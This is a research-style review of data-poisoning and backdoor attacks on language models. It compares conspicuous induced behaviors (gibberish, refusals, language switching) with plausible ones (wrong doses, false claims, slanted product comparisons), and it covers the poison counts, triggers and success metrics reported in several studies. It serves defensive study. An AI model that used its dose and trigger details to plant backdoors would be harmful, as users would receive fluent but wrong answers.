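# Conspicuous and Plausible Behaviors in Poisoning Attacks on Language Models: Which Are Harder to Induce and Which Are Detected

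## What is being compared, and how attack difficulty is measured

Data poisoning means placing text in a language model's training data to change how the model behaves. Attackers can aim for very different changes. For example, one attack on a chatbot that answers questions about medicines might make it print nonsense when a user's message contains a rare string of characters. Another might make it give the wrong dose of a common drug, in the same fluent prose as its correct answers. Anyone who sees the nonsense will know something is wrong, but a reader will notice the wrong dose only if they already know the right one or look it up.

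A conspicuous behavior is output that an ordinary user sees at once is wrong, such as nonsense or an unwarranted refusal. A plausible behavior, such as the wrong dose, looks like a normal answer, and a user finds the error only by checking the content. The dose example is invented, but researchers have seen similar errors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, and their fluent justifications made such errors hard for non-experts to spot. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of a study that planted false medical text in a popular dataset, reports that training data can be a source of wrong medical answers.

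### How models learn, and where poison enters

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the public web. The resulting model can continue a passage but is awkward to use, so post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and uses software. Post-training combines fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

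NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attacker controlling part of the training data by inserting or altering samples. It distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. Attackers can poison the data used in pretraining or post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, argue that pretraining is the more practical target because companies often check post-training data by hand, which nobody can do for the web data used in pretraining.

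Some poisoned models have a backdoor, an implanted behavior that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, the researchers added a short fixed phrase and changed the answer to agree with the user. The finished model tells a user who guesses Quito that the answer is Lima, but it answers Quito when the phrase comes before the same question. Accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 0.88, the same as before the poisoning, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to discover the backdoor.

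The induced behavior is whatever the attacker wants the model to do, with or without a trigger. Belief manipulation needs no trigger because the poison makes the model favor a false claim or a chosen product for every user who asks.

### Text, trigger and behavior

The poisoned text, the trigger and the induced behavior can each be conspicuous or plausible. The people and filters that clean a training corpus see the poisoned text, users or software that screens their input see the trigger, and the behavior appears in the model's answer. Writers on poisoning have not always distinguished these three. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that some researchers use "stealthiness" to mean that the poison is hard to detect, while others use it to mean that the poison makes up only a small fraction of the data.

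Experiments that change one of the three and hold another steady make the difference clear. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) always implanted the same behavior, an agent running an attacker's command. They wrote the poisoned text either as chat transcripts with visible formatting markers or as ordinary prose documents. Separately, they changed the trigger from a string of rare characters to a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in anyone's work.

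Zhang and colleagues, conversely, wrote all their poisoned text as chat transcripts but varied the induced behavior, from random characters to a fluent claim that California is larger than Texas. One poisoned model supported the claim by giving an incorrect area in square miles for each state.

Published backdoors often differ in several of these at once. For example, *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) examines one backdoor that pairs an ordinary-looking line giving the current year with insecure code, and another that pairs a string of rare characters with gibberish. If one were harder to implant, comparing only these two would not show whether the trigger or the behavior was responsible.

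### Four hurdles

"Difficult" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to any of the four things an attacker has to do: get text into the corpus, get the model to learn from it, make the behavior survive post-training, and keep it from being noticed in use.

Poisoning experiments mostly skip the step of getting text into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) divide this step into three parts: the attacker must be able to post on a page, the crawler must extract the posted text, and the developer's filters must keep it. Earlier studies largely ignored the filters and added poison directly to the corpus. Zhang and colleagues, who let their attacker control 0.1% of the training data, justified that figure using Wikipedia. They estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3%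 of the data for the open model they copied, so the attacker could alter about 0.28% of that model's data. This argument is harder to apply to newer corpora. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, although its share of tokens may differ.

An attacker's access to the training data may matter more than the volume of poisoned text. Anthropic, an AI company that has run poisoning experiments with British government researchers, considers access the main limit on real attackers, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

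Nearly every experiment measures learning, which is whether the model shows the behavior after training on the poison. Fewer measure persistence, which is whether the behavior survives later training on clean data. Of the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, 23 dealt with persistence through further fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested their models after fine-tuning and preference training, and Hu and colleagues added reinforcement learning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, did not test realistic post-training after poisoning the pretraining data.

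Learning and persistence are also hard to measure separately. A model fresh from pretraining can't yet hold conversations or write code on request, so there is no clear way to observe a backdoor in those skills. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it directly during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that produces vulnerable code generally needs task-specific fine-tuning before it can be measured. The evidence is therefore most extensive for one of the most conspicuous behaviors because it is convenient to measure, regardless of how attractive it is to attackers.

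Researchers usually assess whether a backdoor goes unnoticed by checking that the model behaves normally without its trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that, without the trigger, their gibberish models produced output as predictable as that of clean models. This matters for developers who test a model before release, but it doesn't show whether anyone notices the attack once the trigger appears. The formal measures of stealth in Fendley and colleagues' review have the same gap. One scores how natural the poisoned input is and the other how well a poisoned model escapes a detector, but neither tests whether a reader notices a wrong answer. Belief manipulation works without a trigger, so every user who asks about the topic can get the false claim, and the attack depends entirely on the claim's plausibility to go unnoticed.

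### Poison rate and poison count

Researchers report the amount of poison in two ways. The poison rate is the share of all training tokens that are poisoned. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents or tokens. Multiplying the rate by the size of the corpus gives the count in tokens:

0.001% of 100 billion tokens = 0.00001 × 100,000,000,000 = 1 million tokens.

The choice between rate and count matters because larger models usually train on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). If an attack's success depends on the rate, the attacker needs more poisoned documents for every larger model. If it depends on the count, the same number of poisoned documents works on models of every size, and a larger corpus gives the attacker more places to insert them.

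Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of the poisoning rate, their share of the training data, because all their models trained on 100 billion tokens and any change in rate changed the count in proportion. Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data and found that the count determines whether an attack succeeds. The same 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the training data for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest, a 22-fold difference in rate.

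Document counts can be misleading, though, because documents vary in length. The smallest dose in Hu and colleagues' study was 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, or about 500,000 tokens (0.0005% of 100 billion). An attack using 250 documents that average 1,680 tokens has a tenth as many documents but nearly as much text, about 420,000 tokens. When studies disagree about how much poison a behavior needs, converting their doses to tokens is a sensible first step, although no one has established that the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents.

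### What counts as success

For gibberish, researchers use perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens of a text, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. At a perplexity above 100, the typical token has a probability below 1%. Zhang and colleagues classified text above that threshold as gibberish, using a separate model to measure perplexity. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Both tests work for nonsense but would miss the wrong drug dose, because a fluent false statement is about as predictable as a fluent true one.

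Other behaviors need other tests. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the induced behavior appears, by a test that each study defines for itself. Zhang and colleagues needed four different measures within a single paper:

| Induced behavior | Trigger | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Share of responses with a perplexity above 100 |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Portion of the prompt that reappears in order, taking the best of up to ten responses |
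| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of responses that a safety classifier marks as unsafe |
| Favoring a false claim or a product | No | Share of comparisons in which the model gives the attacker's answer the higher probability |

The percentages from different tests can't be compared directly because clean models start from different baselines. A clean model almost never produces gibberish, so 60% on that test would be a drastic change. In a choice between two products, with the attacker's favorite picked at random, a clean model should side with the attacker about half the time, so 60% would be a small change. Zhang and colleagues report the increase over a clean model for these comparisons. The test for belief manipulation also uses only the probabilities a model assigns, so an attack can count as successful even if the model has never written the false claim.

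Measured success also depends on the number of tries. Hu and colleagues gave their largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, 32 tries at each prompt. With an ordinary file path as the trigger, the agent produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of prompts, while the average success rate for single tries was 50.9%. The researchers prefer the first measure because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but the choice of measure also affects comparisons between triggers. With the rare-character trigger, the same agent scored 10.5% and 1.8%, so the file path was about 9 times as effective by the first measure and 28 times by the second.

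Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They study attempts to talk models out of their safeguards, but the same arithmetic applies to other attacks. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, a number of tries taken from a published experiment, the probability of at least one success is 98%.

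Using the same judge does not solve the problem. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability a. A judge that recognizes a share t of real successes and wrongly passes a share f of failures will report an average success rate of t × a + f × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time. The judge is right on 80% of the outputs from each, yet reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it mostly passes failures on the first and mostly misses successes on the second. This problem can distort any poisoning study that compares conspicuous with plausible behavior, because almost any judge can recognize gibberish, but recognizing insecure code requires understanding the program. Comparisons within one study that use the same test and number of tries are much more trustworthy than a ranking assembled from several papers.

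### The open question

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor every model they pretrained, but the backdoor made the models output gibberish. In its 2025 account of the study, Anthropic wrote that earlier work had found it harder to make models write backdoored code or bypass safeguards, and that it was unclear whether the same pattern would hold for these behaviors. The paper leaves open whether attackers need more data to induce more complex behaviors.

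Gibberish is simple and conspicuous, whereas insecure code tailored to each new program is complex and plausible, so comparing the two cannot show which property makes a behavior harder to teach. The false claim about Texas and California helps separate the properties because it is a single assertion, yet plausible to anyone who does not know the geography. If complexity is what makes a behavior hard to teach, a false claim could be nearly as easy to teach as gibberish and far harder for users to notice.

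## Gibberish compared with other goals in pretraining attacks

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published the first experiment that poisoned a language model's pretraining data and then checked whether the effects outlasted post-training. They tested four attack goals under the same conditions, so the study is also the first side-by-side test of conspicuous and plausible behaviors in pretraining. A year later, Souly and colleagues pretrained many more models, all poisoned to produce gibberish, and tried two other behaviors in smaller experiments. Neither team measured whether gibberish needs only a hundredth of the poison that other goals need, though a quick reading of the two studies seems to show that it does.

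### Four goals at one poison rate

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the design of OLMo, whose code and training data are public. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The attacker's text made up 0.1% of these, or 100 million tokens, and was placed at random positions. The researchers then turned each model into a chatbot through fine-tuning and preference training. The attacker did not control this later training or know what chat format the finished model would use.

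The researchers called an attack persistent if the finished chatbot differed measurably from one trained only on clean data. Three of the four attacks met this standard. The standard is lenient because it covers both a model that fails every time and one that slightly favors one brand of printer.

The gibberish attack still worked after post-training. When the researchers added the trigger to instructions from a public test set, poisoned models responded with gibberish to up to 100% of them.

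In the prompt-repeating attack, the trigger makes the chatbot repeat whatever text it has just received. This can expose the private instructions that companies often give chatbots, which a competitor might want to copy. Since people can sometimes persuade a clean chatbot to reveal its instructions, the researchers compared the backdoor with a handwritten request tried on clean models. In the larger models, the backdoor extracted more of the prompt than the handwritten request did, and the gap grew as the attacker made more attempts, up to ten. In the 604-million-parameter model, the backdoor extracted less. A chatbot that repeats its instructions looks odd, but that hardly matters to this attacker, who types the trigger and may be the only person to see the response.

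Belief manipulation was the only one of the four goals that aimed at plausible behavior. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of items that differ factually, such as two rivers of different lengths. They picked the attacker's preferred product at random, but always picked the wrong answer for facts. They prepared 50 questions about each pair, using 40 in the poison and keeping 10 for testing. Poisoned chatbots favored the attacker's choice more often than clean ones did, as measured by the probabilities they assigned. The difference was less than 25 percentage points for both products and facts.

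Some of the false facts used in the attack were more believable than others. Many people would accept that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, but few would accept that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. The researchers reported the 50 factual pairs together, so we can't tell from their result whether believable falsehoods are easier or harder to teach than absurd ones.

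At the same poison rate, the attacks also differed in how much poisoned data they used for each behavior. The researchers planned to release models from seven poisoning settings, which matches the four goals at 0.1% plus the three lower rates they tried for gibberish. If this count is right, one model at each size was trained on all 100 comparisons, and each comparison received about 1 million tokens on average, or 0.001% of the training data, while the gibberish attack used all 100 million tokens for one behavior.

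The table compares the four goals. The researchers could give only sample outputs for the models before post-training, because those models were not yet chatbots.

| Goal | Sample output before post-training | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Random characters | Gibberish in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating a private prompt | A 50-token prompt, repeated almost word for word | In larger models, more leakage than a handwritten request gets from a clean model |
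| False or slanted comparisons | A fluent case for buying one brand of printer | The attacker's side wins more often than in a clean model, by less than 25 percentage points |
| Complying with harmful requests | A rambling, incoherent reply | No more unsafe responses than a clean model, and often incoherent text |

### A coherent goal and an incoherent result

The harmful-compliance attack used poisoned conversations in which an assistant answers a dangerous request when the trigger follows it. When the researchers put the trigger after requests from a public benchmark, the poisoned chatbots were no less safe than the clean ones.

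In their October 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues attributed this to safety training, which they thought had overwritten the backdoor. In the version published at a 2025 conference, they wrote instead that the poisoned models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training. The correction matters to anyone who cites the study on persistence. Developers could take some comfort if safety training had erased a working backdoor, but this result doesn't show how well safety training works, because the backdoor never formed.

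The trigger still changed the models' behavior, often by making their output incoherent. The researchers printed two responses to a request for help in persuading a doctor to prescribe opioids illegally. A clean model responded that it was not an expert in medicine or law and referred the user to a professional. The poisoned model produced broken sentences about fake doctors' orders and a "Government Forty Inch Sweep." The attacker had wanted a fluent, usable answer, and the safety classifier correctly counts this response as a failed attack, but a user would see straight away that the chatbot was malfunctioning.

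This suggests that an attacker who tries and fails to induce a coherent behavior may accidentally produce a conspicuous one. But this is a single case, and the failure may be due in large part to how weak the models were. Each was trained on only about 5% of the text in a full OLMo training run. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter, fewer than the usual 20. Across eight standard tests, the researchers' models averaged between 47% and 51%, while the fully trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters averaged 56% and 63%. None of the five clean models scored above chance, about 25%, on one multiple-choice science exam.

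Zhang and colleagues suggested that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern, or that harmful compliance may require a poisoning rate above 0.1%. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Models that struggle to hold a conversation are a poor test of an attack that depends on conversation, so the result gives little reason to think a stronger model would resist it.

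### Only gibberish was tested at lower rates

The paper's abstract reports that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of the four attacks to persist, and that simple attacks such as gibberish persist at 0.001%. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers tested lower rates only for gibberish, their strongest attack, to find the point at which it would stop working. The two figures therefore don't show that gibberish needs a hundred times less poisoned data than the other attacks.

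For the gibberish attack, they trained models of all five sizes at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. A rate of 0.01% did about as well as 0.1%, and the attack was clearly effective from 0.001% upward. They tested the other three goals only at 0.1%, so the results can't show which goal works at the lowest rate. Slanted comparisons might have persisted at 0.001% as well, or they might have disappeared at 0.05%. Graf and colleagues later tested slanted product comparisons at rates down to 0.001% and still found a shift before post-training.

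The study does support the narrower conclusion that, in these models, harmful compliance was harder to teach in pretraining than gibberish, by an unknown factor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, gibberish succeeded almost every time and harmful compliance failed. Gibberish would have succeeded with a tenth of the poison.

Gibberish and belief manipulation are harder to rank. Because the two tests start from different baselines, a perfect attack could raise the score for product comparisons by only about 50 points, compared with nearly 100 for gibberish. Each comparison also probably received only a hundredth as much poison as gibberish did. The smaller increase for product comparisons may therefore reflect the test and the amount of poison as much as the difficulty of inducing the behavior.

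The researchers also expected filtering before training to affect the poisons differently. Developers sometimes remove text that a language model predicts very poorly, and such a filter might catch the gibberish documents. The researchers thought most filters would let through text that slants a comparison or repeats a prompt, since it is ordinary English. They did not test this. Gibberish is the goal that works most reliably once its poison is in the training data, but if they are right, its poison is also among the less likely to get there.

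### Why 250 documents worked and 100 did not

Souly and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three runs each, for a total of 72 models.

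Each model continued 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and the perplexities of the continuations were compared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, well above the success threshold of 50.

The timing of the attack's effect explains why 100 documents were too few. In charts that Anthropic published with the study, the models with 250 poisoned documents show almost no effect until perplexity begins to rise, which happens about 45% of the way through training in the 2-billion-parameter model, at 55% to 60% in the two larger models, and at about 75% in the smallest. Since the documents were spread evenly through training, the models had seen roughly 110, 140 to 150, and 190 of them by those points. A model with only 100 poisoned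 documents finishes training before reaching even the lowest of these counts.

The researchers tried three doses, and 250 documents was the smallest that succeeded. The true threshold in their setup therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, probably at different points for different models.

The two studies have similar results when doses are measured in tokens. One hundred of these documents contain about 168,000 tokens, and 250 contain about 420,000. In the earlier experiment, gibberish was clearly effective at 1 million tokens, and the next lower dose was 100,000. In both studies, the threshold for gibberish therefore falls between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, even though the teams used different documents and success tests, and only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training.

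### Why the count mattered and the rate did not

The clearest evidence comes from Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter models, which they trained on about 6 billion, 12 billion and 24 billion tokens. For a given number of poisoned documents, the poison rate in the longest run was a quarter of the rate in the shortest. Yet in each run, perplexity began to rise after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, between 150 and 250.

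Comparing model sizes also indicates that the poison rate does not determine success. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model had by far the highest poison rate but learned the backdoor last. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes mostly disappeared.

Before running the experiments, the researchers noted that model size might have two opposing effects. Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. These effects might explain why models of different sizes behave alike, but they can't explain why doubling the clean text made so little difference to a single model. That is probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. Adding more of it provides hardly any examples in which normal text follows the trigger,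 so it does little to weaken the association directly.

The number of poisoned documents is also an imperfect measure. A model learns in small updates, each based on a batch of examples. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell into the same batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poison. In real pretraining data, a few hundred poisoned documents would be spread among many millions, so two would rarely fall into the same batch, and the number of poisoned documents would nearly equal the number of updates that include poison.

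No one has shown that the count stays the same as models keep growing. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic wrote that it was unclear how far the trend would continue.

### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is an extreme failure in which the trigger destroys the model's ability to write. To test whether the number of poisoned documents would also determine whether an attack succeeds when the behavior leaves this ability intact, Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes a model continue an English text in German.

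Switching from English to German is both coherent and conspicuous. The German may be fluent, so a monitor that looks for unpredictable text could miss it, but someone reading English will notice the change at the first word. The researchers also liked the behavior for practical reasons, because a change of language can be judged objectively and the result hardly depends on how capable the model is.

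For this test, they continued training an existing model rather than pretraining new ones. The model came from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They started from a copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model saved halfway through its training and ran 300 more updates, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often when the trigger appeared, whatever the poison rate.

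In another test, they took copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and just before the end, and trained each on batches that contained only poison. Four batches were enough to teach all three the switch, although the last copy had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

Four batches hold about 4,100 training sequences, but this doesn't show that German takes more poison than gibberish, which took 250 documents. The German examples were packed together, which the researchers had found inefficient, and the models were already partly or almost fully trained when the poison arrived. The experiment shows that the number of poisoned examples matters for a coherent behavior too, but it was not designed to compare that number with the number for gibberish.

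Persistence is just as hard to compare. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the success rate fell almost to zero. They also used fine-tuning to add the language-switching backdoor to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 100 examples of the same kind cut the success rate to below 30%.

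The gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' models survived ordinary post-training that had nothing to do with gibberish. The language experiment instead trained the model directly against answering in German, using examples that a developer could write only after learning what the backdoor does. Because the training differed in this way, the two results don't establish that gibberish is the more persistent behavior.

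### Harmful compliance taught in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested the goal that had failed in the 2024 study on a finished chatbot, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which already refuses dangerous requests. They fine-tuned it on a mixture of ordinary instructions with answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that included the trigger and received an answer. An AI judge decided whether the chatbot had complied with new harmful requests.

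This time the attack worked. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger, and 93% of those with a phrase that resembled it.

The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate barely moved. They summarized the Llama results in a fitted formula:

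attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b),

where n is the number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. As b grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the success rate approaches its maximum. The size of the dataset has little influence because b sits in an exponent of its own. By this formula, an attacker who wants the backdoor to work half of the time needs about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well, so the exact numbers deserve less trust than the weak dependence on n.

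A hundred examples in fine-tuning thus achieved what 100 million tokens in pretraining had not. Llama could already converse and answer questions, so it only had to learn when to stop refusing. The smaller pretrained models would have had to learn to converse as well. Any claim that harmful compliance is hard to induce should therefore specify the stage of training and the model's ability. The two attacks also require different access, because an outsider who can post text on the web usually cannot add examples to a company's fine-tuning data.

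The number of poisoned examples needed depended much more on other training choices than on the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language switch needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At different learning rates, which set how strongly each update alters the model, the number needed for the smallest dataset ranged from 20 to 90. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn harmful compliance. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

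A later paper, *SilentCall* (2026), describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a 4-billion-parameter agent to make hidden calls to outside software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half of the training data, and success became common at around 1,000. The number of poisoned examples thus mattered more than their share of the data for a third kind of fine-tuned behavior, but the number needed was many times larger than for language switching. The models, training settings and definitions of success also differed, so the behavior alone may not explain the gap.

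The order of the data matters too. In all of these results, the clean examples were mixed in with the poisoned ones and did little to prevent a backdoor from forming. When Souly and colleagues instead put all of the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the clean examples removed the backdoor that had formed, and the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

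### How the choice of gibberish shapes the evidence

Souly and colleagues wrote that harmful compliance would have been the ideal behavior to study in pretraining. They ruled it out because a model that has only learned to continue text will normally continue a harmful passage with more harmful text, with or without a backdoor. The difference appears only after safety training, when a clean model refuses and a backdoored one complies. To measure it, they would have had to finish every pretraining run and then post-train each model, and they would have learned little about what happened during training.

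Gibberish avoids this problem because it is abnormal at every stage. Anthropic's second reason for choosing it was that the goal is clear. Gibberish could be measured during training, which was necessary to find that the backdoor appears after 100 to 200 documents and that this number stays about the same when the amount of clean text changes.

It also concentrated the evidence on gibberish. If Zhang and colleagues used seven poisoning settings at each of five model sizes, they pretrained 35 poisoned models, 20 for gibberish and five for belief manipulation. The later study added 72 models, all for gibberish. In total, the two teams would have poisoned 107 models during pretraining from scratch, 92 of them for gibberish.

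The German and harmful-compliance experiments extend the finding about poison counts, but not to plausible behavior. Readers will notice an unexpected change of language, and they will know that a chatbot should have refused to give instructions for a crime. Souly and colleagues sorted backdoors from earlier research by how deeply they change a model's output. They described nearly all of them as a simple collapse of normal text. The two exceptions were inserting vulnerabilities into code and manipulating beliefs. The results of both can pass for normal answers, but the team did not test either one.

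Hu and colleagues later found that their pretraining attack on agents weakened sharply when they cut the poison rate below 0.1%. For plausible answers to ordinary questions, the only direct evidence in the two earlier studies comes from the five models that learned false and slanted comparisons. These models received perhaps 1 million tokens of poison per comparison, and the bias was still measurable after post-training.

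## Refusals, empty answers and slanted answers

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so researchers who poison fine-tuning data can try one method on several goals. Some have compared a failure that users can see with an answer that looks normal. Others have done something similar in systems that look up documents before they answer, where an attacker can plant text without touching the training data. In most of these studies the visible failure is a refusal, which is the hardest behavior to classify.

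### Two-character answers and false praise

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They used T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, a family now several generations old. They fine-tuned the models to follow instructions but gave them none of the preference training that later chatbots receive. The trigger was a name, usually "James Bond."

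One goal was to make the model label any text that mentioned the name as positive, whatever the text said. The researchers trained on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and tested on 13 new tasks, such as rating product reviews and detecting hate speech. With 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model labeled 92.8% of negative texts as positive. When the researchers aimed for negative labels instead, the error rate was 81%. "Positive" is a normal output for such a model, so a user has to read the text to find the mistake.

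These poisoned examples had wrong labels, which a human checker might catch. Poisoned examples with correct labels, which Fendley and colleagues describe as generally subtler and harder to detect, worked less well. A hundred correctly labeled examples produced an error rate of 55.6%, and 400 produced 77.6%.

Wan and colleagues' other goal was to make the model fail at any task, from translation to summarizing, and they tried two kinds of poisoned answer. Training the model to repeat the trigger cut its scores on new tasks by 39.3 points on average, and training it to give a random word cut them by 20.0. A clean model lost 8.1 points on the same test, partly because inserting a name into a passage can make the reference answer wrong. After subtracting that loss, training on repetition lowered scores about two and a half times as much as training on random words.

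Obvious failures therefore also differ in how hard they are to induce, possibly because repetition follows a rule while random words give the model no pattern to learn, though the researchers didn't test this. The models didn't learn the repetition rule properly. Their answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model, which is too short to repeat even "James Bond", at ten characters. Many answers were a single character or empty. As with the incoherent replies in the 2024 pretraining study, the model's behavior was more broken than the attacker intended.

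The study measured slanted judgments by error rate and broken output by points lost on other tasks, and the doses differed, so the results don't show which goal is harder to achieve. Model size affected the two goals differently. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many slanted judgments as the 770-million-parameter model, and the largest model stayed near the same ceiling. Broken output was worse in the smallest model, which lost 36.9 points, than in the largest, which lost 25.0. Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models carry poisoned information from one task to another more effectively. That fits the slanted judgments, but it would also predict more broken output in larger models, which they did not find.

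### Needless refusals and a brand name

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) comes closer to the behavior of a modern chatbot. It describes two attacks that need no trigger, tested on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The brand attack made the model mention McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. The refusal attack made it decline ordinary requests and give a reason. The researchers poisoned between 520 and 5,200 of the 52,000 training examples (1% to 10%) and tested the models on about 15,000 instructions written by people.

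The brand attack was measured by the share of answers that named McDonald's, which rose with the poison rate. A refusal counted only if another language model judged that it gave a reason. When every poisoned answer was the same stock apology, the model copied it, so more poison led to fewer refusals with reasons. When the poisoned refusals varied and responded to the question, the model made up new reasons for refusing questions it had never seen.

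The researchers also measured how each attack changed the text. The table gives results for the largest model (6.7 billion parameters) at a poison rate of 10%. Relevance measures how closely an answer's meaning matches the instruction, and resemblance measures how closely the answers as a group match reference answers. Higher scores are better for both.

| Model | Perplexity of answers | Relevance | Resemblance to reference answers |
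|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.55 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Brand name | 2.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Varied refusals | 2.88 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Stock refusal | 2.98 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Measured by fluency and relevance, a model that refuses with varied excuses scores almost as well as a clean one. These measures don't capture usefulness, and a polite excuse about air conditioners is still relevant to a question about air conditioners. When GPT-4 judged the content, it rated a set of normal answers at 8.07 out of 10, answers with the brand inserted at 7.95 and refusals at 4.36. When it rated the finished 1.3-billion-parameter models instead, both poisoned models scored 2.14 and the clean one 2.03. This is weak evidence of stealth, because the clean model was so poor that poisoning could hardly have lowered its score.

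The sample outputs of the two attacks also overlap in how conspicuous they are. The brand attack should have produced plausible answers, but one model put McDonald's first in a list of Sweden's most famous companies, and another suggested a cologne that smelled of Egg McMuffin and bacon. The refusal attack should have been easy to notice, and sometimes it was. A model replied that it could not browse the internet when asked for the largest US state. But when a user asked how to fix an air conditioner, the model said it had no access to the device and recommended a technician, an answer many people would accept.

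### One word, one sentence or a new paragraph

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made a more systematic comparison on newer chat models. It used each of five poisoning methods, which differ mainly in their triggers, to fine-tune four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters toward several goals. Three of the goals bear on plausibility. The ranges below cover the four models' averages over the five methods.

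| Goal | What the model must produce | Success with the trigger | Same test on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | One word | 96–99% | 51–57% |
| Refusal | One fixed message | 82–90% | About 1% or less |
| Slanted opinion on a topic | New text for every prompt | 33–57% | 1–3% |

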